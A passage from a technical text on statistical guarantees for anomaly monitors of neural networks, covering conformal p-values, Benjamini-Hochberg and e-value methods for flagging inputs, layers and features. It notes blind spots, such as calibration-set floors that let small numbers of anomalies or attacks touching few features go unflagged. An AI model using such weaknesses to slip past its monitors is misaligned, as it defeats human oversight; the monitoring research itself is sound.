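Calibrating a combined score gives each input one valid p-value, but an operator who screens thousands of inputs still has to decide which to flag. With a fixed false-alarm rate, most flags can be false when anomalies are rare, as in the earlier batch of 10,000 inputs. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of flags that are false, by adapting its cutoff to the batch. An operator can also run it on the layers or features of a single input, but the conditions behind its guarantee are harder to meet there.

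### How the procedure works

For m p-values and a target FDR of q, the procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍ₘ₎.
2. Find the largest k for which p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/m.
3. Reject the hypotheses with the k smallest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

Suppose ten inputs have the p-values 0.001, 0.012, 0.031, 0.038, 0.20, 0.34, 0.47, 0.61, 0.78 and 0.93, and q is 10%. The cutoffs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and so on up to 0.10. The third p-value is above its cutoff, but the fourth is below its cutoff and no later one is, so k = 4. The procedure flags the first four inputs, including the third. Bonferroni would flag only the first.

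A cutoff of t flags at most mt normal inputs on average, so mt divided by the number of flags is a rough upper estimate of the share of flags that are false. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure picks the cutoff that gives the most flags while keeping this estimate at or below q. In the example, the estimate is 10 × 0.038/4 = 9.5% at a cutoff of 0.038 and 10 × 0.031/3 = 10.3% at a cutoff of 0.031.

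The number of calibration inputs limits how few inputs the procedure can flag. With 999 calibration inputs, no p-value is below 0.001. In a batch of 10,000 inputs with q = 10%, the cutoff for the k-th smallest p-value reaches 0.001 only at k = 100, so the procedure flags either nothing or at least 100 inputs. If the batch contains ten anomalies, the procedure will almost certainly miss them all, however extreme they are. Flagging as few as ten inputs requires at least 9,999 calibration inputs.

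### Inputs that share a calibration set

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their theorem for independent p-values, but conformal p-values in a batch are dependent because they share a calibration set. In *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) extended the theorem to a form of positive dependence called PRDS ("positive regression dependency on each one from a subset").

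To define it, call a set A of possible p-value lists increasing if raising any p-value in a list never takes the list out of A. "All ten p-values exceed 0.2" describes such a set. The p-values are PRDS if, for every true null hypothesis i and every increasing set A,

P((p₁, …, pₘ) ∈ A | pᵢ = x) never falls as x rises.

Loosely, a higher p-value for one normal input never makes the other p-values tend lower. Under this condition, the procedure keeps the FDR at or below (m₀/m)q, where m₀ is the number of true null hypotheses.

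Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values for different inputs are PRDS if the scores have no ties and the normal inputs are independent of one another and of the calibration set. To see why, we can sort the n calibration scores together with the score of one normal input, from highest to lowest. The input's place in this list determines its p-value, and the other n scores form the calibration set. Moving the input one place down raises its p-value and replaces one calibration score with a higher one. Every other input in the batch then has at least as many calibration scores above it as before, so no other p-value can fall.

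The argument holds even when anomalous inputs depend on each other, as a hundred copies of the same attack prompt would. It does not cover dependence among normal inputs, such as successive messages in one conversation.

Sharing a calibration set of n inputs gives the p-values of any two normal inputs a correlation of exactly 1/(n + 2). This correlation is weak, but its effect can add up in a large batch. Bates and colleagues show that if an operator uses Fisher's rule to test whether an entire batch is normal, and the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a nominal 5% test has a false-alarm rate of about 20.5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps its guarantee for any batch size.

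### What a reviewer of 100 flags can expect

Suppose the procedure flags 100 of 1,000 inputs with q = 10%. The theorem bounds the false share of flags only on average over batches and calibration sets, so this list could contain three false flags or thirty, not necessarily the ten a reviewer may expect. The average counts a batch without flags as having a false share of zero. If every batch consisted of 1,000 normal inputs, the procedure could raise no flags in 90% of batches and only false flags in the other 10%, and the FDR would be 10%. Benjamini and Hochberg point out that no procedure can control the expected false share among batches with flags, because that share is always 100% when every input is normal.

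The 10% does not apply to each flag separately either, because the flagged input with the smallest p-value is usually less likely to be a false alarm than the one with the largest.

When many inputs are anomalous, the procedure is stricter than it needs to be, because the FDR is at most q times the share of normal inputs. Storey's correction estimates that share from the large p-values, which come mostly from normal inputs. If 460 of 1,000 p-values exceed 0.5, the estimate is (1 + 460)/500 = 92.2%, and for q = 10% the operator can run the procedure at 10%/0.922 = 10.8%. This correction can fail for PRDS p-values in general, but Bates and colleagues proved that it keeps the FDR at or below q for conformal ones.

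In their outlier searches with this correction and a target FDR of 20%, the actual FDR varied considerably between calibration sets. On mammography data it averaged 18.7%, with a 90th percentile of 28.6% across data splits. On forest-cover data the average was only 9.9%, but the 90th percentile was 29.7%. Calibration-conditional p-values lowered the 90th percentile to about 20% or less on all seven datasets, with some loss of power.

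### Layers of a single input

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, applied to the layers of one input, rejects at least one layer exactly when p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα/K for some k. The Simes rule flags the input under the same condition. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the procedure rejects any layer therefore applies the Simes rule, and its false-alarm rate depends in the same way on how the layers are related.

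The theorem for inputs does not apply to layers, because its proof assumes that the other scores are independent of the input whose p-value we condition on, and scores from two layers depend on the same input. PRDS is not guaranteed for layers, since the known result for normally distributed scores without negative correlations does not cover Mahalanobis distances. Strong dependence alone does not rule PRDS out, however, because identical p-values have the property. Magesh and colleagues therefore give an insufficient reason when they state that layer p-values are not PRDS because they are highly dependent.

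Without PRDS, an operator can divide α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, the factor in Hommel's rule. A counting argument shows where it comes from. If the procedure rejects exactly ℓ layers of a normal input, charge 1/ℓ of the false alarm to each of them. A p-value between the (j − 1)-th and j-th cutoffs can only be rejected together with at least j − 1 others, so it receives a charge of at most 1/j. With cutoffs of jα/K, a layer's p-value falls in that interval with probability α/K. Adding the charges over all K intervals and all K layers gives

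false-alarm rate ≤ α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the same division controls the FDR under any dependence, even when some of the null hypotheses are false. Their procedure, called Benjamini-Yekutieli, is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure run at this smaller level. They call the joint distribution that makes the full factor necessary "quite bizarre, and rarely encountered in practice", and they report that for two negatively correlated normal scores, the FDR without the division exceeds α by very little at the usual levels. The factor is probably much larger than necessary for most sets of layers, but an operator who drops it relies on an untested assumption.

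### Eleven scores on an image classifier

In 2022, Magesh and colleagues built an image monitor on this version of the procedure. It computes one conformal p-value for each of K scores, sorts them, and flags the image if, for some i,

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ iα/(C·K), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

The harmonic sum allows for any dependence between the scores. The factor 1 + ε, with ε > 0, makes the guarantee hold for the calibration set in use. The theorem guarantees that, if the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of that set.

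At each cutoff, a score's true false-alarm rate follows the Beta law. The proof requires all these rates to be at most 1 + ε times their nominal values. With K scores and K cutoffs, the calibration set is large enough if each rate exceeds this limit with probability at most δ/K². When all the rates are within the limit, the counting argument above gives a bound of α, because the extra factor in C offsets the excess over the nominal values.

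For 11 scores with α = δ = 10% and ε = 1, the smallest cutoff is 0.15%, and we calculate that the condition needs about 10,600 calibration images. The Bonferroni version from Magesh and colleagues, which has one cutoff per score, needs about 2,000 under the same settings. They used 5,000 images, which is too few for the main version to satisfy the condition at any confidence level with ε = 1. With ε = 2, 5,000 images are enough for almost 90% confidence, but the cutoffs are a third lower. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller set may still work.

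In the experiments, the false-alarm rate stayed below the theoretical bound for both networks and both kinds of normal image tested. It came close to the bound for ResNet34 on house numbers (SVHN) and stayed well below it for DenseNet on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The calibration images came from the training sets, so the networks had probably already seen them, which makes this a weaker test of the theorem.

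For ResNet34 the 11 scores were:

- five Mahalanobis scores, one per layer;
- five Gram scores, which measure how far the products of pairs of channel values at a layer fall outside their range on training images of the predicted class;
- one energy score, computed from the network's final outputs.

DenseNet had four layers' worth of each, for nine scores. The table shows the percentage of foreign images caught at a false-alarm rate of 10%, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. Each range covers the foreign collections SVHN, LSUN, ImageNet and iSUN.

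| Scores used | ResNet34 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, next-to-last layer only | 82.8 to 91.0 | 82.8 to 93.0 |
| Gram, summed over layers | 92.3 to 96.0 | 80.0 to 90.0 |
| Energy | 73.2 to 81.2 | 42.4 to 96.9 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers, combined | 87.9 to 98.1 | 93.2 to 96.4 |
| All 11 or 9 scores, combined | 97.0 to 98.0 | 94.6 to 97.8 |

The main gain from combining different kinds of scores was consistency. On ResNet34, the combined Mahalanobis scores detected 97% to 98% of the images from three anomalous datasets, and adding the Gram and energy scores changed those rates by less than one percentage point. On house numbers, though, the additions raised detection from 87.9% to 97.1%. Using all the scores therefore loses little on the anomalies that one kind of score handles well and avoids that score's worst failures. It was not always the best choice, however. With house numbers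 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the anomaly, DenseNet detected 97.6% of anomalies with the Mahalanobis scores alone and 95.2% with all nine scores.

Magesh and colleagues got weaker results with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, where they left out the energy score. The combined scores detected 72.8% of house-number images on ResNet34 and 70.8% on DenseNet. On DenseNet, the Gram baseline alone detected 77.9%.

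The Bonferroni version's detection rate was about one percentage point lower than the main version's on ResNet34 with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, and 1.3 to 3.4 points lower on DenseNet. That comparison holds the false-alarm rate equal, so it doesn't reflect the effect of the harmonic sum, which makes every cutoff in the main version stricter by the same factor. If both versions used their guaranteed cutoffs, the cutoff for an image that is extreme on only one of 11 scores would be about three times stricter under the main version.

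Magesh and colleagues argue for using this kind of test instead of adding up the scores. Suppose two scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and an anomaly raises the mean of one by 1 and lowers the mean of the other by 1. The distribution of their sum doesn't change, so a test on the sum with a 5% false-alarm rate catches only 5% of such anomalies, while the Simes rule at the same level catches 17%. If the anomaly raises both means by 1, the sum catches 41% and Simes 32%.

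Their experimental comparison is less informative on this point. The "naive averaging" rule that they beat by 3 to 18 points is a majority vote, which flags an image when at least half of the scores exceed their thresholds. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about calibrating a sum or a maximum of the raw scores.

### Which features are abnormal?

After an alarm, an analyst may want a list of the abnormal features. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can supply one, unlike the Simes rule. The FDR is then the expected share of listed features whose null hypothesis is true.

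When features are correlated, the share of flagged features that are false discoveries may not measure what the analyst cares about. The null hypothesis for a feature is that its value on this input comes from the same distribution as on normal inputs. Suppose an attack changes a single neuron, and 200 sparse autoencoder features partly depend on that neuron. All 200 null hypotheses are then false, so all 200 features count as true discoveries, even though they reflect the same change. The procedure finds features that behave differently but does not identify which of them caused the difference.

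Repeated discoveries also allow more false ones. A list with 200 true discoveries can contain 22 false ones and still have a false share below 10%. If all 200 have the same cause, grouping the features by cause gives one real cause and perhaps 22 imaginary ones. Merging near-duplicate features before testing would reduce this problem, as long as the analyst chooses the groups without looking at the input being tested.

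Correlation also tends to concentrate false rejections on a few inputs, for example when 200 features rise and fall together on normal inputs. The average false share can then meet its target even though a few lists consist largely of errors. An analyst who reads lists only for flagged inputs is more likely to see these lists, because normal inputs with many extreme features are more likely to be flagged. The guarantee averages over all inputs, including those with empty lists, so it does not cover the flagged inputs alone.

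Nothing ensures that feature p-values are PRDS, so a guarantee that holds under any dependence requires the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure. For 16,384 features the harmonic sum is 10.3, so using this procedure with a 10% target is the same as running the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at slightly less than 1%. With 999 calibration inputs and a 10% target, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can list features only if at least 164 have small enough p-values, and the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure raises that minimum to 1,685. An attack that disturbs 50 features would leave both lists empty, however large the disturbance.

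### Merging layers first, then testing inputs

A monitor with many layers and many inputs can first combine the layers of each input into one p-value, then run the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure over the inputs. The validity of the second step depends on how the first step combines the layers.

Bonferroni and Hommel give a valid p-value for each input under any dependence between layers, but valid p-values need not be PRDS across inputs. The rank argument works for a single score because a normal input that moves down the list always leaves a higher score in the calibration set. This can fail with two layers, because a higher merged p-value can come with a lower score at one layer and a higher score at the other, so the calibration scores need not all move in the same direction.

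PRDS can fail when a monitor merges two layers with Bonferroni. Suppose normal inputs in the top 1% at either layer score low at the other, while normal inputs between the top 1% and the top 5% at one layer have the same rank at the other. The batch also contains an anomaly that scores low at layer 1 and exactly at the cutoff for the top 5% at layer 2. Its merged p-value depends on how many calibration inputs are in the top 5% at layer 2.

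Suppose we pool a normal test input with a large calibration set. If the test input has the smallest possible merged p-value, it has the highest score at one of the layers. Half the time that is layer 1, and its layer 2 score is then low. If its merged p-value is about 6%, it is near the top 3% at both layers, so it takes one of the top ranks at layer 2 and leaves one fewer for the calibration inputs. A higher p-value for the normal input therefore goes with a lower average p-value for the anomaly, which violates PRDS.

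The effect in this case is half a calibration input on average, which would hardly change the FDR. Other dependence structures might raise the FDR more, and the theorem no longer bounds it. One way to restore a guarantee while keeping worst-case merging is to apply the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure over inputs. It works under any dependence, but for a batch of 1,000 it divides q by 7.5, in addition to the correction already made for merging the layers.

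Calibration-conditional p-values are less wasteful. Once the calibration set is fixed, independent inputs have independent p-values, even after the monitor merges each input's p-values across layers. If the adjusted p-values of all 32 layers are simultaneously valid with probability 1 − δ, then with the same confidence the merged p-values are valid and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the FDR for that calibration set.

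Combining the raw layer scores first and calibrating once is simpler. Each input then has a single score from a fixed function, so the theorem of Bates and colleagues applies directly, however the layers depend on each other. The operator needs 999 calibration inputs with a combined score, or 31,999 with Bonferroni over 32 layers, to be able to flag ten inputs in a batch of 1,000 at q = 10%.

The first stage can also merge inputs instead of layers. Bates and colleagues divided test data into groups of ten, used Fisher's rule to get one p-value per group, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with Storey's correction to the groups. An operator might similarly group messages by account, if the normal messages are independent. Fisher's rule is nearly valid for groups this small. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the correlation of 1/(n + 2) between p-values raises a nominal 5% to about 5.1%.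 On handwritten digits, the method found 96.8% of the abnormal groups, each containing several outliers, with a target FDR of 10%. Testing digits one at a time found 41.7% of the outliers with a target of 20%. Grouping increases power, but a flagged group does not show which of its inputs are abnormal.

### Bounds on the false share in the batch at hand

A reviewer with 100 flags may prefer an error guarantee for those flags to one for the average over many batches. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) gives an upper bound on the false discovery proportion, the actual share of false flags in a batch. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every cutoff at once, so the operator can choose a cutoff after seeing the results.

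The method uses the fact that conformal p-values depend only on ranks. If all m inputs in a batch are normal and exchangeable with the n calibration inputs, the joint distribution of their p-values is the same for every detector, as long as there are no ties. A computer can therefore simulate it with uniform random numbers:

1. Draw n + m random numbers, treat n of them as calibration scores, and compute the m p-values.
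2. For every cutoff t, record the share F(t) of p-values at or below t.
3. Record the largest value of (F(t) − t)/√(t(1 − t)) for t between 0.01 and 0.99.
4. Repeat many times and take a high quantile c of these largest values.

With probability 1 − δ, the number of normal inputs with p-values of t or less is then at most m(t + c√(t(1 − t))) for every t in that range. Dividing this bound by the number of flagged inputs gives a bound on the share of flags that are false. Both bounds still hold when the batch contains anomalies, because replacing normal inputs with anomalies cannot increase the number of false flags.

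For the batch of 1,000 with 100 flags and q = 10%, the Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff is 1%. If the operator had fixed that cutoff in advance and used 999 calibration inputs, the number of false flags would be at most 16 with 90% confidence. A bound that covers every cutoff is higher, roughly 23. The reviewer can then be 90% confident that at least about 77 of the 100 flags are real anomalies.

Song and colleagues describe two ways to tighten the bound. One uses the fact that loosening the cutoff can't add more false flags than total flags. The other uses the number of large p-values to limit how many inputs in the batch can be normal. With 1,000 calibration inputs, 1,000 test inputs and a confidence target of 90%, the bound held at every cutoff in 96 of 100 simulated trials.

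They also tested what happens when an analyst changes the target error rate, q, after seeing the results. In data on how strongly drugs bind to proteins, the analyst ran the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with q at 5% and raised it by 5 percentage points at a time until the procedure selected at least 5% of the candidates. The final q underestimated the actual share of false selections, while the new bound stayed above it. An operator who relaxes a monitor until it produces enough flags makes the same mistake if he reports the final q as the error rate.

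The bound holds for a combined score that the operator has calibrated once. It does not extend to p-values merged from several layers, because their joint distribution depends on how the layers are related, and the simulation would have to model that relationship. Song and colleagues note that covering all cutoffs makes the bound conservative at any single one, including the Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff. They also leave differences between calibration and test data to future work.

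When no single input stands out, a lower bound on the number of outliers may be more useful than a list of flagged inputs. Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2024), in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*, compute such a bound by testing sets of inputs. They conclude that a set contains at least one outlier only if a test rejects the hypothesis of no outliers for that set and for every larger set in the batch that includes it. The lower bound for any group S is the size of S minus the size of its largest subset for which they could not draw this conclusion.

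This bound can fail only if the test rejects the set of all normal inputs in the batch, which happens with probability at most δ. Otherwise no set of normal inputs is rejected, so the number of normal inputs in S is at most the size of its largest unrejected subset. Because this holds for every group at once, the operator can choose S after seeing the data. The test can be the Simes rule without Hommel's factor, since conformal p-values are PRDS across inputs. Magnani and colleagues prefer rank tests when the signals are weak. On simulated particle collisions, their lower bounds were much more informative than the number of individual events that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure could flag.

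## What do e-values offer when the dependence is unknown?

Bonferroni, Hommel and Benjamini-Yekutieli hold under any dependence because each includes a correction for the worst case. E-values can be combined across dependent layers without such a correction. An e-value is a non-negative number computed from the data whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the null. Vovk and Wang (2020), in *E-values*, interpret an e-value as the result of a bet. Suppose an operator pays one dollar to bet that an input is abnormal and gets E dollars back. If the input is normal, the bet returns at most one dollar on average, so a return of 50 dollars is a reason to doubt that the input is normal.

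To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, the monitor flags an input when E ≥ 1/α. This works because of Markov's inequality. Each false alarm contributes at least 1/α to the average, so if more than a fraction α of normal inputs had such large e-values, the average would exceed α × 1/α = 1. In symbols,

P(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α × (expected value of E) ≤ α.

The threshold is 20 at α = 5% and 100 at α = 1%. The false-alarm rate reaches α only if E is always 0 or 1/α, so for most e-values this test is stricter than necessary. The same inequality makes 1/E a valid p-value, and Vovk and Wang prove that no other conversion from e-values to p-values does better.

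### Averages and products

Suppose K layers each produce an e-value for one normal input. Each e-value has an expected value of at most 1, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even if the terms depend on each other. The average of the layers' e-values therefore has an expected value of at most (1 + … + 1)/K = 1, so it is itself an e-value. A weighted average also works if the weights add up to 1 and the operator fixes them in advance. By comparison, the average of valid p-values must be multiplied by 2 to remain a valid p-value.

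Vovk and Wang also prove that whenever a rule that treats the layers alike gives a combined e-value above 1, the plain average is at least as large. Suppose such a rule turned the values e₁, …, e_K into a number b larger than both 1 and their average. Let a be the larger of 1 and the average. Normal inputs could produce these K values in random order with probability 1/a, and zeros at every layer otherwise. Each layer's e-value would then be valid, because its expected value is at most 1. But the rule would give b with probability 1/a, so the expected value of its output would be at least b/a, which exceeds 1, and the output would not be a valid e-value.

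Multiplying e-values would build up evidence much faster, but it needs a stronger condition. If the e-values are independent, the expected value of their product is the product of their expected values, so the product is an e-value. The product is also an e-value if each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier ones, which may hold for evidence that arrives over time. E-values from layers that process the same input generally do not meet this condition. Suppose three identical layers each have an e-value of 4 for a quarter of normal inputs and 0 for the rest. Their product is 64 for that quarter, so a monitor with a threshold of 20 would flag 25% of normal inputs instead of at most 5%.

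### An e-value from calibration scores

An operator can compute an e-value directly from a calibration set if the scores are positive. For calibration scores s₁, …, sₙ and a new score s, the conformal e-value is

E = (n + 1) s / (s₁ + … + sₙ + s).

The proof again uses exchangeability. If we compute the same ratio for each of the n + 1 scores, the ratios add up to n + 1. If the new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, all the ratios have the same expected value, which must be 1. The introductory examples in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) include the soft-rank e-value, a related construction for exchangeable data.

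The ten calibration scores used earlier range from 48 to 75 and add up to 608. A new score of 71 gives E = 11 × 71/(608 + 71) = 1.15. A score of 90 gives 1.42 and a score of 900 gives 6.57, although both have a conformal p-value of 1/11, because the e-value depends on the size of the score as well as its rank.

This ratio is a poor measure of evidence for Mahalanobis distances, because normal inputs all have fairly large distances. With 999 calibration scores averaging 60.8, an input would need a score of about 1,240 to reach an e-value of 20. The operator can improve the measure by first applying a fixed increasing function to every score. With exp(s/5) in place of s, the ten calibration scores give an e-value of 2.2 for a score of 71 and 10.1 for a score of 90, close to the maximum of 11.

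However, a steep function makes the e-value sensitive to errors in the calibration set. If the set mistakenly included one anomalous input with a score of 110, that input would dominate the sum, and the e-value for a score of 90 would fall from 10.1 to 0.2. The conformal p-value would rise only from 0.09 to 0.17.

### Converting p-values into e-values

An operator who already has p-values can convert them. Vovk and Wang show that a decreasing function f turns every valid p-value into an e-value exactly when the area under f between 0 and 1 is at most 1. One family of such functions is κp^(κ−1), for κ between 0 and 1. Setting κ = 1/2 gives

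E = 1/(2√p).

Converting p-values to e-values loses a lot of evidence. A p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2, and reaching 20, the threshold for a nominal 5% test, takes a p-value of 0.000625. A single detector tested this way would flag only about one normal input in 1,600.

Averaging does not recover this loss. For the five p-values from the merging examples, the conversion gives:

| p-value | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
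|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-value | 7.91 | 3.54 | 2.89 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

The average e-value is 3.2, far below the 20 needed at the 5% level. Inverting it gives a p-value of 0.31, while Bonferroni gives 0.02. Changing κ helps little. Even choosing κ after seeing the p-values, which would not be valid, could not raise the average above about 5.1.

### When is a majority vote valid?

A different conversion does much better at a fixed α. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, discuss an all-or-nothing e-value, which equals 1/α if p ≤ α and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is at most α × 1/α = 1. The test E ≥ 1/α flags the same inputs as the ordinary test p ≤ α, so with a single detector the conversion loses no detections.

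We can use all-or-nothing e-values to derive a valid majority vote. Suppose each layer votes for an alarm when its p-value is at most α/2, and the monitor flags the input if at least half of the layers vote for an alarm. Each layer gets an e-value of 2/α if it votes for an alarm and 0 otherwise. For a normal input, each e-value has an expected value of at most (α/2) × (2/α) = 1. The average over layers is 2/α times the share of layers that vote for an alarm, so it reaches 1/α exactly when at least half of them do. By Markov's inequality, the false-alarm rate is at most α under any dependence between the layers.

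Without halving α, the monitor's false alarm rate could exceed α. If 32 layers each voted at the 5% level, 5% of normal inputs could trigger layers 1 to 16, and a different 5% could trigger layers 17 to 32. The monitor would then flag 10% of normal inputs.

By the same argument, each layer can vote at a threshold of kα/K if the monitor requires at least k of K votes. Vovk and colleagues credit this rule to Rüger. Its merged p-value is K/k times the k-th smallest p-value, and k = 1 gives Bonferroni. Requiring more votes allows a looser threshold at each layer, so the rule needs fewer calibration inputs. The table shows this for 32 layers at α = 1%.

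| Votes required | Threshold at each layer | Smallest usable calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bonferroni) | 0.031% | 3,199 |
| 4 | 0.125% | 799 |
| 8 | 0.25% | 399 |
| 16 (half) | 0.5% | 199 |

The operator has to choose k before seeing the p-values. A vote that requires 16 layers will miss an anomaly that affects only one layer. For the five p-values above, a vote that requires three layers uses a threshold of 3% and only just flags the input at α = 5%.

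An operator who doesn't want to settle on one k can give layers partial credit. Let h = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, and let the cutoffs be jα/(Kh) for j = 1 to K. A p-value between the (j − 1)-th and j-th cutoffs gets a credit of 1/j, and the monitor flags the input if the credits add up to at least 1. A credit of 1/j corresponds to an e-value of K/(αj), which has an expected value of at most 1. For five layers at α = 5%, p-values of 0.008, 0.012 and 0.017 get 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 1.08, so the monitor flags the input even if the other two layers look normal. Hommel's rule gives a combined p-value of 0.065, so it doesn't flag the input. The grid harmonic rule, Vovk and colleagues' improvement on Hommel's rule, is based on this idea of partial credit.

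They also prove that if a rule for merging p-values under any dependence cannot be improved, then for any fixed α, some weighted average of converted p-values reaches 1/α whenever the rule flags an input. So at a fixed α, converting p-values and averaging them cannot beat the best p-value rules, but it can be used to construct them. The smooth conversion 1/(2√p) did badly above because it is not tailored to one α, but the operator can use the same e-value at any α or combine it with later evidence. Wang and Ramdas note that an all-or-nothing e-value is of little use for combining with later evidence once it is zero.

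### The resolution floor returns

A conformal e-value cannot exceed n + 1, because the new score cannot be larger than the sum that includes it. If one of K layers reacts strongly and the others contribute nothing, the average is at most (n + 1)/K. Flagging the input then requires

n + 1 ≥ K/α,

which is the same floor as for Bonferroni. Layers that behave normally have e-values near 1, so together they add only about 1 to an average that has to reach 100 at α = 1%.

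Even this is optimistic, because a layer's e-value gets close to n + 1 only if the new score, after any transformation, is much larger than the sum of all the calibration scores. The conversion 1/(2√p) is far worse, because the smallest conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1) and the largest converted e-value is therefore √(n + 1)/2. If only one layer out of 32 reacts, detection at α = 1% would then need about 41 million calibration inputs.

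An operator who has all the layer scores therefore gains little from e-values when making a single decision about one input. Calibrating one combined score requires only 99 inputs at a 1% error level, and the guarantee also holds under any dependence between layers. E-values are more useful when the operator has to combine results from separate calibrations, screen a batch of dependent inputs, or choose the error level later.

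### e-BH, from layers to a batch

Wang and Ramdas designed a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values, called e-BH. For m inputs and a target FDR of q, it has three steps:

1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest, e₁ ≥ e₂ ≥ … ≥ eₘ.
2. Find the largest k for which eₖ ≥ m/(kq).
3. Flag the k inputs with the largest e-values, or none if no k qualifies.

Suppose ten inputs have e-values of 60, 52, 40, 12, 3, 1.1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and q is 10%. The thresholds are 100, 50, 33.3, 25 and so on. The third e-value is the last one above its threshold, so e-BH flags the first three inputs, even though the first e-value is below its threshold.

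e-BH is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure applied to 1/e, but its guarantee holds without a condition such as PRDS. If e-BH flags R inputs, each has an e-value of at least m/(qR), so 1/R is at most q/m times that e-value. Each false flag adds 1/R to the share of flags that are false, so that share is at most q/m times the sum of the e-values of all the normal inputs. If m₀ inputs are normal, the expected value of that sum is at most m₀, so the FDR is at most (m₀/m)q. This holds under any dependence between the e-values because the proof only adds their expected values.

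A monitor with many layers can therefore average the e-values over layers for each input, then run e-BH over the inputs. The FDR stays at or below q even if the layers share a calibration set and the inputs are successive messages in one conversation, as long as each normal message on its own is exchangeable with the calibration inputs. Merging the layers with Bonferroni and then running the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does not guarantee this.

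E-values still require many calibration inputs. To flag ten inputs out of 1,000 at q = 10%, e-BH needs each of the ten to have an average e-value across layers of at least 1,000. If only one of 32 layers reacts to each anomaly, reaching that average takes about 32,000 calibration inputs, about as many as Bonferroni needs.

The proof also shows that if the e-values are slightly wrong, with an expected value for normal inputs of at most 1.1 instead of 1, the FDR is at most 11% instead of 10%. Wang and Ramdas know of no comparably simple result for methods based on p-values. An analyst can also discard inputs from the batch for any reason, even after looking at the e-values, and run e-BH on the rest with m still set to the original batch size.

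Wang and Ramdas do not recommend e-values for every problem. If e-values can only be obtained by converting p-values, they expect e-BH usually to be no more powerful than the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. When conformal p-values for a batch come from one combined score, PRDS holds under the conditions of Bates and colleagues, so the operator has no reason to convert the p-values to e-values.

### Averaging over random splits

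One of the better uses of e-values in anomaly detection is to handle a different kind of dependence, between repeated analyses of the same data. Normal data is split at random into a part for building the detector and a part for calibrating it, so two analysts with the same data can flag different inputs. Repeating the analysis with new splits gives several results for each input, and these results depend on each other in complicated ways.

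Bashari, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values*, average these results. For each split, they find the cutoff t that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would use at one tenth of the final FDR target, using a slightly modified estimate of the false share. An input that scores below t gets an e-value of 0. An input that scores t or more gets

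E = (n + 1) / (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least t).

The method averages each input's values over the splits and applies e-BH to the averages. Because t depends on the whole batch, a normal input's value may have an expectation above 1. But the expected sum of the values over all normal inputs is at most m, and the proof that e-BH controls the FDR at q needs only this bound.

The lower target makes it easier to flag inputs. Suppose a batch has 1,000 inputs, with 1,000 calibration inputs and a final target of 10%. If 100 inputs pass the cutoff at a 1% target, at most one calibration input does, and each passing input gets an e-value of about 500. To flag 100 inputs, e-BH requires each one's e-value to average at least 100 over the ten splits, so passing in two splits is enough. With a 10% target for the cutoff, up to ten calibration inputs could pass. If ten did, the e-values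 would be about 91, and even an input that passed in every split would fall short of 100.

Bashari and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with 100 measurements per input. They used 1,000 normal inputs for training, another 1,000 for calibration, and 1,000 test inputs. Of the test inputs, 10% were outliers with shifts in five of the measurements. They used ten splits and a target FDR of 10%, and repeated the analysis 100 times on the same data. The comparison method, AdaDetect, uses one split and trains a classifier to tell the training inputs from a mixture of the calibration and test inputs.

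AdaDetect and the averaging method both kept the average share of false flags below the target, and averaging made the flags more consistent between repeats. Averaging also found more outliers than AdaDetect when the shifts were large, but fewer when they were small. With large shifts, increasing the number of splits from 1 to 30 made the results more stable and raised power. With a single split, the averaging method had less power than AdaDetect, because e-BH allows for any dependence, which has no benefit when there is only one split.

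They also tried giving more weight to splits where the classifier clearly separated the highest scores from the rest. On four real datasets, with five random forests and five support vector machines as the models, this weighting found more outliers than equal weighting did. The weights can use the calibration and test scores as long as the calculation does not distinguish between the two groups.

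An operator could use layers instead of splits, because the proof does not require the ten models to use the same measurements. With the numbers above, an anomaly would have to pass the cutoff at at least seven of the 32 layers for the average to reach 100. The method would suit anomalies that appear at many layers, but not those that appear at only one.

### More flags from the same e-values

e-BH often leaves part of its permitted error unused. Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, recover some of it with a principle they call e-closure. The operator needs an e-value e_S for every set S of inputs, valid if S is exactly the set of normal inputs. A set of flags F is acceptable if, for every S,

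(number of inputs in both F and S) / (number of inputs in F) ≤ q × e_S.

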